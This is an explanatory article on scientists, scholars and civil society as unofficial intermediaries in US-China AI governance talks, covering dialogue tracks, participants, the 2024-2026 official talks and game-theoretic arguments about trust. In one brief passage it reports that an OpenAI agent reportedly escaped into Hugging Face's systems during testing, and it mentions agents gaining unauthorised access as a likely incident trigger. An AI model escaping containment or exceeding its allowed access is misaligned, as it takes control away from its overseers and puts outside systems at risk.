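# Scientists, academics and civil society as intermediaries between the United States and China on AI governance

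## Who the intermediaries are and how unofficial talks work

The United States and China build most of the world's frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems), and each regards the other as its main rival in AI. Their governments have rarely held official talks about the technology's dangers. Scientists, university scholars, company researchers and former officials from both countries meet much more often, usually at the invitation of a non-profit organisation. They act as intermediaries when they carry information, proposals or assurances from one side to the other. The organisations that bring them together are intermediaries too, but the term as used here excludes anyone in government.

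People disagree about how useful unofficial talks are to AI governance, meaning the rules and institutions that steer how people build and use AI. Defenders argue that intermediaries see consequences officials miss and can reach agreement where governments cannot. Sceptics reply that governments decide these things alone, that many participants are not independent, or that the contact itself helps a rival. Much of this argument depends on who attends which kind of meeting and whether anything they say there binds anyone.

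### Track I, Track 1.5 and Track II

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track I is official talks between governments. Track II is unofficial talks among people who hold no government post, such as scholars, scientists and former officials. Joseph Montville, then an employee of the US State Department, coined both terms in 1981 in "Foreign Policy According to Freud", an article he wrote with William Davidson for the magazine *Foreign Policy*. Their interest was psychological, and they wanted workshops where members of hostile groups would get to know each other and learn to see the conflict from the other side's point of view. They called this contact "strategically optimistic" but held that it could not replace official diplomacy, which has the threat of force behind it.

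According to KPBS's September 2026 report *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI*, organisers of unofficial meetings on AI hope for policy recommendations that both sides can accept, and governments sometimes use the meetings as back channels. Unofficial talks are called Track 1.5 when some serving officials take part, usually in a private capacity.

All three kinds of talks took place in the late summer of 2026. Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University and the think tank New America, took part in several Track II discussions on AI in Shanghai and Beijing. A Track 1.5 meeting in Beijing on 25 August, the third in a series that began in 2023, also had AI on its agenda. MLex's *China-US Track 1.5 dialogue explores AI, trade cooperation* (2026), a summary of a Chinese state television report, lists Chinese government agencies and think tanks, and American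 participants such as the Asia Society, a non-profit organisation. The only officials in that list are Chinese, so there may have been none on the American side. In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng led a round of Track I talks on AI, as UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported.

In practice, these meetings differ in how far a speaker's words commit a government. If Bessent makes an offer in official talks, China can hold the United States to it. Sacks speaks for herself, so her hosts learn what one well-informed American thinks. A serving official at a Track 1.5 meeting can try out a phrase, see how the other side reacts, and disown it the next day.

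Some events fit none of the labels well. On 12 November 2026 Liu Haixing, who heads the International Department of the Chinese Communist Party, addressed a "U.S.-China Political Dialogue" in Beijing. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold political dialogue in Beijing* (2026) reports that representatives of American political parties and businesses met Chinese government departments, think tanks, universities and "civil society organizations". The report does not mention AI, but the guest list matters for any claim about civil society, because organisations that attend a political event alongside party and state bodies may be quite unlike what an American reader understands by the term.

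### Epistemic communities

An epistemic community is a network of people who may attend meetings on any track or none. The political scientist Peter Haas gave the term its standard definition in the journal *International Organization* in 1992. He defined it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy makers need. The members must also share values, beliefs about cause and effect, standards for judging whether a claim is valid, and a policy aim. Such networks often cross borders, and governments turn to them when officials face a problem that they do not understand well.

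The best candidate between the United States and China is the group of senior computer scientists who meet in the International Dialogues on AI Safety. Several of them also advised on or helped write the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence by experts from many countries. Their work reaches policy circles, as when the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of the country's oldest foreign-policy think tanks, cited the report in May 2026 to argue that AI capabilities were advancing rapidly and that managing the risks had become a global issue. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, describes this in its newsletter issue *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026).

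It is less clear whether these scientists meet Haas's full definition. They share a worry and, roughly, an account of how things could go wrong, including through loss of control, where an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. They seem weakest on shared standards. In the same month Xiao Qian, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, was still proposing technical exchanges on model evaluation (testing an AI system for dangerous abilities or behaviour) and a dialogue on basic terminology. Xiao was writing about the two countries, not these scientists, but one would expect a mature epistemic community to have supplied common tests and terms already.

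### The participants

University scientists can tell whether a proposed safeguard would work, and their standing does not depend on a product. But they have no concessions to offer and cannot commit a government to anything. Many have also never had full access to the most capable models, which companies keep to themselves.

Company scientists do have that access, and they often know what a system can do months before anyone else. But they also have employers, trade secrets and a commercial stake, and the other side knows it. In September 2026, American AI companies pushed for a global agreement to slow the development of the most advanced systems. KPBS reported that the proposal was poorly received in China. Chinese listeners had an obvious reason to be suspicious, since a slowdown might keep American firms in the lead.

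Policy scholars know how the other government argues, and they write much of the material that later meetings discuss. Around the May 2026 summit between Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, Xiao called a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic" and suggested narrower steps, including joint or parallel exercises on AI risks and a way for the two sides to communicate about AI incidents. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai also wanted incident reporting and early warning, but only if they were reciprocal. She wrote that China would not let itself be "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States alone had defined. Four months later, the two governments announced a channel for AI incidents.

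Scholars may have supplied the idea and governments picked it up, or scholars may have said early, and in public, what their officials already had in mind. The dates fit both explanations equally well. The Concordia newsletter says only that these views do not reflect official policy but help to shape the domestic debate. Scholars mostly lack hands-on knowledge of the models, and people in power are rarely obliged to listen to them.

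Former officials know which office makes a decision and what it would refuse. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February 2026. On the American side, the retired Air Force general Jack Shanahan has taken part in Track II talks on military AI. Sarah Beran, who was the top China official on President Joe Biden's National Security Council, is the incoming president of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. But former officials' access declines with time. Some Track II participants told KPBS that the Trump administration engages less with the dialogues than its predecessors did, and having served under Biden may not help a former official engage it.

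The convenors are the organisations that choose the topic, send the invitations and keep a series going when relations turn sour. They vary a good deal:

- The National Committee, a New York non-profit, has worked on exchanges with China since at least 1972, when it sponsored a visit by American table-tennis players. It runs several Track II dialogues. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, runs others, including one on economics that takes in AI.
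- The Safe AI Forum is much younger and narrower. It organises the International Dialogues on AI Safety, so its guests are mainly scientists.
- Concordia AI works from inside China. Much of its usefulness to foreigners lies in reading, translating and explaining: its newsletter gives English readers access to arguments that Chinese scholars make to each other.

A good convenor brings continuity and trust but cannot carry out what its guests agree on. Track II talks also need some government support on both sides to function, according to Scott Kennedy, who takes part in the economics dialogue. Officials, in turn, use convenors as a platform for public statements. On 10 November 2026, Bessent chose the National Committee as his audience when he set out what Washington wanted from the coming official AI talks.

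### What happens at a meeting

Unofficial meetings follow much the same conventions on any subject. Participants speak in a private capacity, so a scholar from a state university does not formally represent the state, and a serving official does not present a ministry's position. Many organisers adopt the Chatham House Rule, under which people may use what they hear but may not reveal who said it or who else was there. Some series end with a public statement, while others publish nothing. Sacks considers publishing nothing an advantage because people speak more candidly about sensitive matters when they need not agree on a text. Participants often brief officials at home privately afterwards, which is the main difference between a Track II meeting and an academic conference.

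These conventions make it easier for participants to say something useful, but they also make the results hard to check. The people most likely to know what a meeting achieved have agreed not to reveal who said what, and most public testimony about Track II comes from people who believe in it.

Beran's account is more informative than most because she describes the cycle from the government's side. She was in government when direct talks between the two militaries stopped after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in 2022. Her side floated ideas in Track II dialogues about how the talks might resume, at what level and on which topics. Officials then "took it back into the formal channels", as she told KPBS, and negotiated there. At their 2023 summit in Woodside, California, Biden and Xi agreed to restart the military dialogue.

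In this case officials both supplied the ideas and closed the deal. They used the unofficial meeting to find out whether a proposal stood a chance while the usual channel was closed. Beran is about to run an organisation that hosts such talks, so she has some reason to favour them, but she is describing her own use of them in office, which is better evidence than a participant's guess about his own influence. Kennedy's claim is similarly modest. He says the talks give each side a "road map" of the other's views and likely reactions, and can buy time and prepare the ground, but do not fill a vacuum of leadership.

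### The official talks, 2024 to 2026

Writers on diplomacy call Track II participants "non-state actors", meaning simply that they are not governments, but in the two governments' AI talks the term refers to terrorists, criminals and other malicious users. An agenda item on non-state actors therefore does not mean that civil society will take part in the talks. In May 2026 Bessent described the planned talks as "aimed at halting proliferation of powerful AI models … to non-state actors". He did not define the term in that remark, but "proliferation" is a word used about weapons, and he was clearly not referring to groups such as think tanks. Xiao used the term in the same way when she warned about cyber and biological attack capabilities.

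China calls the channel the China-US AI Dialogue. The United States calls it the Super Intelligence Dialogue because Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for all AI, though researchers normally reserve the word for systems far beyond human ability. China's foreign ministry said it "respects" the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* (2026), but did not adopt it.

- May 2024, Geneva. The two governments held their first official meeting on AI risks. The Americans wanted to talk about risk and misuse, the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions, and no second round followed. Biden and Xi did agree that November that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.
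- May 2024 to May 2026. The governments held no formal discussion of AI risks for two years. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called publicly for a revival of the Track I dialogue at Davos in January 2026.
- 13–15 May 2026, Beijing. Trump and Xi agreed to set up an intergovernmental AI dialogue. Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks. They took about four months.
- Mid-September 2026, United States. Bessent and He held the new dialogue's opening round shortly before the next summit; China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) appeared on 21 September. China's commerce ministry called it the "first dialogue" on AI, but Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) gives the full phrase, which is the first under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. Geneva came earlier.
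- 23–25 September 2026, Washington. At the second summit of the year the two sides confirmed the dialogue, planned another round for November and agreed to open a channel for AI incidents. The Chinese version is in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the White House's.
- 19 November 2026, Shenzhen. Trump and Xi met for about an hour, as Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported. Bessent later said that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, an understanding that, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement recorded. The next day Trump announced "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*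 (2026) noted that he gave no details.
- 27 November 2026. UDN gave this as the confirmed date for the next round of the dialogue. The date rests on that one report, and it remains unconfirmed that the round took place. Three days beforehand, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as due that month.
- 14–15 December 2026, Miami. The leaders of the G20 group of large economies are due to meet. Trump told Fox News that Xi planned to come, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). On 4 December he said only that China would have some representation, as MyPortal's *Τραμπ* (2026) reported.

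Economic officials run this channel, and preparations for the November round took place within the trade consultations. Bessent told the National Committee that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Exchanging such practices is specialised work for a treasury. A more basic gap is that the two governments did not say what counts as an incident when they announced the incident channel.

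People outside government have been working on how a planned US-China channel for reporting AI incidents would operate. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* (2026), Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group says a likely trigger is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, gaining unauthorised access to websites in either country. He says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then need a common threshold for notifying each other, and probably technical staff to operate the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects a higher threshold, such as an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

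*玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, raises similar questions. Its author had spoken to core Track II participants, organisations that shuttle between the two countries, and a person involved in the Chinese side of the negotiations. The questions for the November dialogue included which events to report, how quickly, what information to share, and what should happen if one side fails to report.

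## The case for relying on scientists and civil society

Supporters of unofficial talks think that scientists and scholars can supply five things that governments dealing with AI are short of: knowledge of the systems, time to study them, freedom to try out an idea without committing to it, a common technical language, and contacts that continue when relations break down. Few think that these outsiders can replace governments. The five claims are separate, so someone can consistently believe that officials are short of time and doubt that research cooperation would survive a crisis.

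### Who understands the systems

The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a mid-2026 briefing on the planned official talks, describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments. The people who know how to test a frontier model and the people with power over it are mostly not the same.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has the US government's largest group of people who can evaluate frontier models. But companies submit their models voluntarily, and CAISI cannot block a release. Bessent has the president's authority to run the talks with China, but his staff is small and his department has rarely dealt with AI. The government has also struggled to keep experts. In April 2026 the White House pushed out CAISI's new head, Collin Burns, four days after he started, because he had worked for the AI company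 Anthropic.

China has a similar problem. Its foreign ministry represents the country in AI talks but cannot assess an AI model itself, and it ranks too low to direct the agencies that run AI policy. The ministry relies on outside experts, including those at a Tsinghua University institute whose founding dean, Xue Lan, also chairs a national expert committee on AI governance.

Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, uses the same phrase for a different divide, between the companies, universities and specialised safety organisations that hold the knowledge and the government that holds the authority. A government can close a gap between a weak agency and a strong one by reorganising itself, but if the knowledge is mostly outside government, officials will need intermediaries for a long time. The Asia Society's analysts want stronger agencies, but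 they also consider Chinese scientists such as Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi the most likely source of the technical skill and trust that official talks will need. They add that American officials, including those at CAISI, have so far not engaged seriously with these scientists.

For the claim to support intermediaries, ignorance has to be one of the things keeping the governments apart. The failed Geneva meeting of May 2024 is the obvious place to check, and the people who have studied it or took part disagree:

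- The Asia Society's analysts say the channel lapsed primarily because generalist diplomats and White House staff ran it, with little technical skill and no authority over frontier models.
- Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, calls the meeting "shambolic". In his account the two sides had not agreed on an agenda and arrived expecting different things.
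- Seth Center, who led the State Department's delegation, blames a Chinese decision. He told the interviewer in WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026) that the Chinese side "chose not to take the AI risk seriously" and sought geopolitical advantage.

Scientists could have supplied the missing knowledge and scholars could have helped with an agenda, but neither could have done much about a government that preferred not to engage. Center attended the talks, though he represented one of the two sides and had every reason to blame the other. He does think a group of researchers in China has since come to take the risks more seriously, which strengthens the case for relying on scientists and civil society.

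### Who has the time

R. David Edelman, a former US official now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, makes a more modest argument in Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), a podcast recorded with Hass. He says that people in government "don't have a lot of time to be sitting, developing 100-hour dialogues", so they rely on outsiders to do the long studies and to find options that officials might not have thought of. This argument would hold even if scientists forecast no better than officials.

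Chinese supporters propose much the same division of labour. Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, want unofficial groups to take on the questions that take time to settle, such as what the key terms mean, what legal basis cooperation could have, and how to classify weapons by their degree of autonomy. Xu and Sun (2024), in *The U.S.-China AI Dialogue Would Benefit From More Stakeholders*, add that AI moves faster than diplomacy, so work that waits for an official meeting may be out of date by the time it starts.

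One weakness is that officials too busy to write a 50-page study may also be too busy to read one. By May 2024, scholars from Brookings and Tsinghua had been discussing military AI for nearly five years. Xiao and her colleague Zhu Rongsheng published their suggestions about two weeks before the Geneva meeting, and Brookings's *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* (2024) had appeared earlier that April. If Hass is right about Geneva, the governments still arrived unprepared. Edelman seems aware of the problem. He says that a Track II dialogue can never have better access than official talks and can at best contribute better ideas.

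The studies also have to concern things that governments might do. In September 2026, Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat who now works on AI safety, asked seven former officials with experience of US-China negotiations and six people from Track II and AI safety work to rate twelve possible topics for official AI talks. The former officials gave only two topics a better than even chance of progress: nuclear risk, and the use of new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. The Track II and AI safety group was more hopeful about nearly every topic.

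Thirteen people drawn largely from one man's contacts are weak evidence, and the former officials among them may have sat through too many failed meetings to judge a new subject fairly. But if they are right, intermediaries are using some of their hundred hours on proposals that have little chance. Kimmel proposes that governments say what they need. After the May 2026 summit, the US government invited public comments on a planned US-China Board of Trade, and he wants it to do the same for the AI talks.

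### Trying out an idea without owning it

A government that makes a proposal in official talks risks having the other side reject it publicly, or treat it as a concession and ask for more. Opponents at home may also attack the government for making it. When a retired ambassador suggests the same idea at a private meeting, a refusal embarrasses nobody in office. Edelman says that governments have "total deniability" over what comes out of such talks. He compares them to a United Nations expert group on cybersecurity in which he took part for years. Experts there worked out common understandings, and governments then adopted some or none of them.

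"Total" is a little strong for the dialogue that he and Hass take part in. According to Xiao and Zhu, the organisers invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. Either government could disown what the scholars said, but it could hardly claim to be unaware of it. That is probably as it should be, because the scholars' ideas can have no effect on policy unless they reach officials.

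Other dialogue series draw the line between private and public differently. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy Consensus Agreement* (2025) came out of four days of off-the-record talks in Beijing among former officials, scholars and people from industry. The document lists the delegates and their agreed positions, but does not show who resisted what.

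A deniable proposal is useful only if the listener believes that somebody in the sender's government is interested. Otherwise it is one professor's opinion, and a polite reception does not show how the other government would respond. But if the backing is too obvious, the sender can no longer disown the idea. The intermediary must also report the reaction accurately, even when it is unwelcome. Long-running series of meetings have an advantage because, after several years, participants have some sense of who briefs whom and whose earlier hints led to results.

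### A common technical language

Scientists in both countries can often settle a disagreement by testing, which diplomats cannot do. If two engineers disagree about whether a model can write working attack code, they can agree on a test and run it. Yanzi Xu and Sun Chenghao, a fellow at Tsinghua's security centre, argue that this makes scientists a calming influence, because collaboration on benchmarks and testing protocols helps make a dialogue less political.

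The two countries also need to clarify what they mean by the terms they use. In July 2026 Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable". Kimmel points out that such language can mean protecting users or protecting China's own technology and national security against foreign threats. Two governments could sign a statement containing those words without agreeing on what they mean. Scholars have the patience to work through these differences. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had settled 25 terms by April 2024, though they still disagreed about how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence.

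The claim depends on scientists taking part in the talks, and in 2024 Xu and Sun complained that they were mostly absent. Foreign-policy and military specialists filled most Track II meetings on AI, so the meetings focused on geopolitics. The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the clearest exception. Industry has also gained some presence. In May 2026 Xiao hosted a discussion of Track II for her centre's podcast, Tsinghua CISS's *Can AI Dialogue Rebuild Trust?* (2026). Her guests included Fu Hongyu of Alibaba's research institute, and the agenda included what companies could contribute from first-hand experience.

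The case also depends on technical methods staying neutral, and they do not always. Chinese researchers have argued that nobody can properly assess a system's safety without access to it. This is a reasonable point about method, but the Asia Society notes that people in Washington can easily hear it as a demand for sensitive American technology. Xiao, who wants a permanent joint technical working group, thinks the main obstacles to preventing misuse of AI are "less technical than political". If she is right, a shared vocabulary will do little to persuade the two governments to seek an agreement, though it will make one easier to write once they do.

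### Cooperation that needs no treaty

The most ambitious claim is that research can continue when diplomacy stops. Yaqi Li, a recent graduate in international relations, makes it in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay published at the University of California San Diego. Li distinguishes policy cooperation, where governments coordinate rules and enforcement, from research cooperation, where people jointly produce technical knowledge, definitions and risk assessments. In Li's account, policy cooperation broke down under the second Trump administration while research cooperation grew. Research cooperation needs no diplomatic agreement, government budget or political sponsor. Foundations can pay for it, and universities and independent organisations can host it.

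Li gives three reasons why AI research should be especially durable:

1. Both countries face the same technical dangers, and the closer their systems come in ability, the more useful it is for each to learn what the other has found.
2. AI has no mature equivalent of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the body that assesses climate science for governments, so informal networks do work that no official institution does.
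3. Many of the people involved know each other from places such as Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, and they can find another route if one channel closes.

Xiao describes an incident that fits the first of these well. During testing, an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an open-source model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain it. This required no treaty, because anyone can download an open model.

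Li contrasts all this with climate policy, where cooperation relied on high-level political support, including joint declarations by Barack Obama and Xi and a channel between the envoys John Kerry and Xie Zhenhua. Li says that cooperation shrank sharply when Trump withdrew that support in his first term. China has also interrupted cooperation, suspending climate talks after Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022, as Kimmel recalls.

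But the comparison is lopsided because it sets official climate diplomacy against unofficial AI research. Official AI diplomacy also stopped for more than two years after Geneva. The fair comparison would be between AI researchers and climate scientists, and Li does not examine whether climate scientists kept working together. For all the essay shows, research may be more durable than diplomacy in any field. That would still help the supporters' case, but the explanation would not be specific to AI.

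Li and Xiao also give conflicting accounts of cooperation between the two countries. Li writes that it intensified, and cites a March 2026 meeting at which researchers from the Safe AI Forum and scholars at Fudan University compared their countries' rules for frontier AI. Li also cites the launch of a Chinese AI safety research network in February 2025, but this is weaker evidence, since a Chinese network is not by itself cooperation with Americans. Xiao, writing in September 2026, says that chances for Chinese and American researchers to engage directly "have become increasingly limited". She asks for venues, online or in third countries, where people could take part without risking future travel or exchanges.

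Both could be right. Organised dialogues have multiplied, and Kimmel cites a Concordia AI count of twelve Track II series between China and the West. Ordinary contact between researchers may have shrunk at the same time. That would weaken Li's third reason, because people form the friendships that sustain a network by studying and working in the same places. Research can proceed without a treaty, but researchers still need visas and employers who do not punish them for attending meetings.

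Li concedes that little of this research reaches policymakers. For example, there is no procedure for passing the scholars' agreed definitions to the US standards agency. Li proposes formal liaisons with standards bodies, hiring people from Track II dialogues into government, and regular briefings. Li also doubted that the two governments would agree on any framework for AI during this administration. The governments agreed to talk in May 2026, so the research contacts outlasted that break in official talks. How useful those contacts are now depends on whether officials draw on them.

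### From a private meeting to an official act

The restoration of contact between the two militaries in 2023 and 2024 makes it possible to trace most of the path of a single idea. According to Yun Sun's *U.S.-China Mil-Mil Dialogue* (2024), China cancelled communications between regional commanders, annual policy talks between defence officials, and meetings on safety at sea after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022. For sixteen months, the two militaries had little direct contact except through their embassy attachés. When a Chinese balloon drifted over the United States in 2023, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his counterpart on a crisis telephone line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call. By that summer, dangerous encounters between ships and aircraft had made renewed contact a priority for the Biden administration.

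American officials therefore knew what they wanted but not what terms China would accept. Beran used Track II talks to sound out what level and topics would be acceptable before officials negotiated. A proposal can fail over even these details, because talks between people of the wrong rank can look like a slight, and one side may stay away if it finds the agenda insulting.

Officials acted quickly once Biden and Xi had agreed at Woodside in November 2023 to resume military talks. The two countries' top uniformed officers spoke by video link on 21 December. Defence policy talks resumed in Washington on 8 and 9 January 2024, for the first time since September 2021 according to the Pentagon. Michael Chase, a deputy assistant secretary of defence, led the American team and Major General Song Yanchao led the Chinese one (Breaking Defense, 2024). Talks on safety at sea resumed in Hawaii in April,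 and the defence ministers met in Singapore on 31 May.

The beginning and end of this story are well documented, but the Track II step in the middle depends on Beran's account. She has not said which meeting it was, who took part on the Chinese side, or how closely the final terms matched what the Americans had suggested. The policy talks and maritime meetings, which made up most of what resumed, existed before 2022, so the private meetings at most helped restart them.

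Sun offers a simpler explanation: both leaders wanted calmer relations in a difficult year. This is compatible with Beran's account, since the leaders may have revived the talks for that reason while the private soundings helped them avoid a quarrel over rank and agenda. Giving Track II more credit would require evidence that the talks would have resumed later or not at all without it, and neither account contains any.

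Efforts to improve crisis communication between the two militaries support the same conclusion. Unofficial groups spent years holding detailed dialogues and simulating crises to work out how the militaries might keep an incident from escalating, while official talks made little progress, according to the United States Institute of Peace's *How to Break the Impasse in U.S.-China Crisis Communication*. Even after the Woodside summit, contacts through the restored military line were limited, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. When a working group on crisis communication met in Washington in early November 2026, it was still discussing which mechanisms to develop.

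The same kind of private work had very different results, most likely because in 2023 both governments had already decided they wanted to talk. Supporters can fairly say that the AI incident channel now has similar backing from both governments. Trump and Xi have agreed to have one, and the remaining details are the sort of question that Beran's colleagues took to Track II.

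## The case against relying on them

Some sceptics of unofficial contact say that it achieves nothing, because governments make the decisions and talk cannot remove their reasons to race. Others say that it does harm, because a rival learns from it. Both can be true of the same meeting, which may do nothing to encourage restraint and still reveal information to a rival.

The weeks before the September 2026 summit are decent evidence that governments make the decisions. KPBS described Track II talks on AI as "buzzing" at the time. Meanwhile, the Trump administration accused Chinese companies of stealing intellectual property by "distilling" American models, which means training their own models on the answers of better ones, and threatened sanctions. Beijing scorned the American export controls on chips and accused Washington of running a "Cold War playbook". The scholars at those meetings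 had no power to lift sanctions or license chip exports. Relations might have been worse without the meetings, but nobody has shown that.

### When a messenger can change a decision

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, used two games to explain why states that would all prefer peace may still arm against each other. In the Stag Hunt, hunters catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Everyone prefers stag, so a hunter leaves his post only if he doubts that the others will stay. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does best by cheating while the other cooperates, and if they play only once, cheating is the only rational choice.

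An illustration with invented numbers shows what a messenger could do in each game. Two governments each choose whether to restrain their most dangerous AI work or to race ahead. Each government's payoffs are:

| | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| **It restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **It races** | 3 | 2 |

These payoffs make a Stag Hunt. If the other side restrains with probability *p*, then on average restraint is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is the better choice only if 4*p* is more than *p* + 2, which means *p* has to be above 2/3.

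Suppose a government puts *p* at 0.6. Restraint is then worth 2.4 and racing 2.6, so it races. If the other government reasons the same way, both get 2 when they could have had 4. Now suppose a scientist whom the government trusts comes home from a meeting and convinces it that *p* is 0.7. Restraint is then worth 2.8 and racing 2.7, so the government restrains itself, even though neither the technology nor the balance of power has changed.

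So a messenger can matter a great deal, but only if the government's starting estimate falls within a fairly narrow range. A government that starts at 0.8 doesn't need a messenger, and one that starts at 0.3 would have to more than double its estimate.

A messenger can also point out an option that officials have overlooked. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared what would happen if Britain built a line, if Russia built one, and if both did, and concluded that Britain should build. He never considered that neither might build, a possibility that a visitor from the other side could have mentioned.

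If the payoff from racing alone is 5 instead of 3, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. The expected payoff from racing is then 3*p* + 2, which is more than the 4*p* from holding back for every possible value of *p*. Even a government that is certain of the other's restraint gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back, so no message about the other side's intentions helps, even from an honest messenger.

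A lot therefore depends on what leaders think a lead in AI is worth. Those who expect the leading country to gain a lasting military advantage will value racing alone at 5 or higher, while those who expect it to lose control of its own system will value racing alone much lower. The best reply from supporters of intermediaries is that scientists can inform leaders about the technology as well as about the other government. If their evidence convinces leaders that racing alone is worth only 3, the game becomes a Stag Hunt again, and trust matters again.

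But a government can get that evidence from its own scientists. Contact across the border adds the knowledge that the other government has also seen the evidence and takes it seriously. This is useful in a Stag Hunt, but it is much less than supporters sometimes claim these meetings achieve.

Repeating the game can also make cooperation rational. Jervis notes that cheating stops being the only rational choice if the players expect to meet again indefinitely, and Robert Aumann, a game theorist, argued in his Nobel Prize lecture that the theory of repeated games can account for trust and cooperation among selfish players. In the version where racing alone is worth 5, suppose that each government holds back until the other races, then races in every round after that. A government that races first gains 1 immediately (5 instead of 4) and loses 2 in every later round (2 instead of 4). Restraint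 is rational as long as the government values each round at least a third as much as the one before it.

That condition is easy to meet, but it applies only if each side notices when the other cheats and there are later rounds. People who think the first country to build a very powerful system will settle the contest for good do not expect later rounds. Jervis suggests breaking one large bargain into a series of small ones, so that neither side can lose much before finding out that the other has cheated. Intermediaries could help design these steps, but only governments can take them.

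### Promises that cost nothing

The example so far assumes that the government has reason to believe its messenger. Aumann questioned this in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). In the Stag Hunt, a government that has already decided to race gets 3 if the other side restrains and 2 if the other side races, so it promises restraint to encourage the other side to restrain. A government that really means to restrain makes the same promise, so no one can tell the two apart by what they promise.

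Economists call such messages cheap talk. Sending them carries no penalty and commits nobody to anything, so the fact that someone sent them is no evidence that they are true. Jervis adds that even a government that wants to cooperate has reason to understate what it would gain by cheating and exaggerate what it would gain from cooperation, because that reassures the other side. A wise listener therefore discounts messages from sincere governments too.

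A respected scientist can make a government's promise of restraint somewhat more credible, because he has a reputation to lose, but he cannot guarantee it. He can only report what he knows. A government that plans to race can tell its own scholars that it plans to hold back, and they will repeat this abroad in good faith.

Experiments suggest that people are, at least sometimes, more trusting than the theory predicts. In *Pre-Play Communications and Credibility*, Gary Charness tested Aumann's claim with a version of the Stag Hunt in which one player could send the other a message. Without messages, players made the cooperative but risky choice 35 per cent of the time. When the sender chose the message before the action, the figure was 94 per cent after a message promising to cooperate. When the receiver knew that the sender had acted before sending the message, the results were not statistically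 different from those without messages.

The United States and China are already building frontier AI systems as fast as they can, and each knows the other is doing so. A promise of restraint would therefore come after the action had started, and in the laboratory game, promises made after a player had moved did not work. The comparison isn't exact, because governments can change course and the player's move was already fixed. A laboratory game is also very different from a decision about national security.

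The reliability of talk also depends on the payoffs. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, found that talk generally pushed players towards the better outcome, but that agreements were fragile when each player strictly preferred the other to make a particular choice. In the illustration, a racing government prefers a restrained rival because it then gets 3 instead of 2. If racing alone gave it only 2, it would gain nothing by deceiving its rival, and its promise of restraint would become believable. So anything that makes a solitary lead less valuable also makes talk more reliable.

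Given Aumann's point, intermediaries are still useful when they bring evidence that is hard to fake. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) describes a recent example. Shanghai AI Lab developed its own tests for extreme risks, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the American company Anthropic, said the results were similar to what his company had found. A diplomat can easily praise safety, but producing test results that match a competitor's takes work. The results show that a Chinese laboratory can measure certain dangers, but not that the Chinese government would hold back any AI work because of them.

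Inspection is better still, because a government that wrongly expects restraint from its rival loses less. Suppose monitoring lets a restrained government spot a racing rival early enough to catch up partly, which raises its payoff in that case from 0 to 1. Restraint is now worth 3*p* + 1, and it beats racing whenever *p* is above 1/2. The government that put *p* at 0.6 would now choose restraint, even though its opinion of the other side has not changed. A sceptic would conclude that people should spend less effort on building trust and more on ways to do without it. Supporters can fairly answer that diplomats will not invent the methods of inspection, so somebody else has to.

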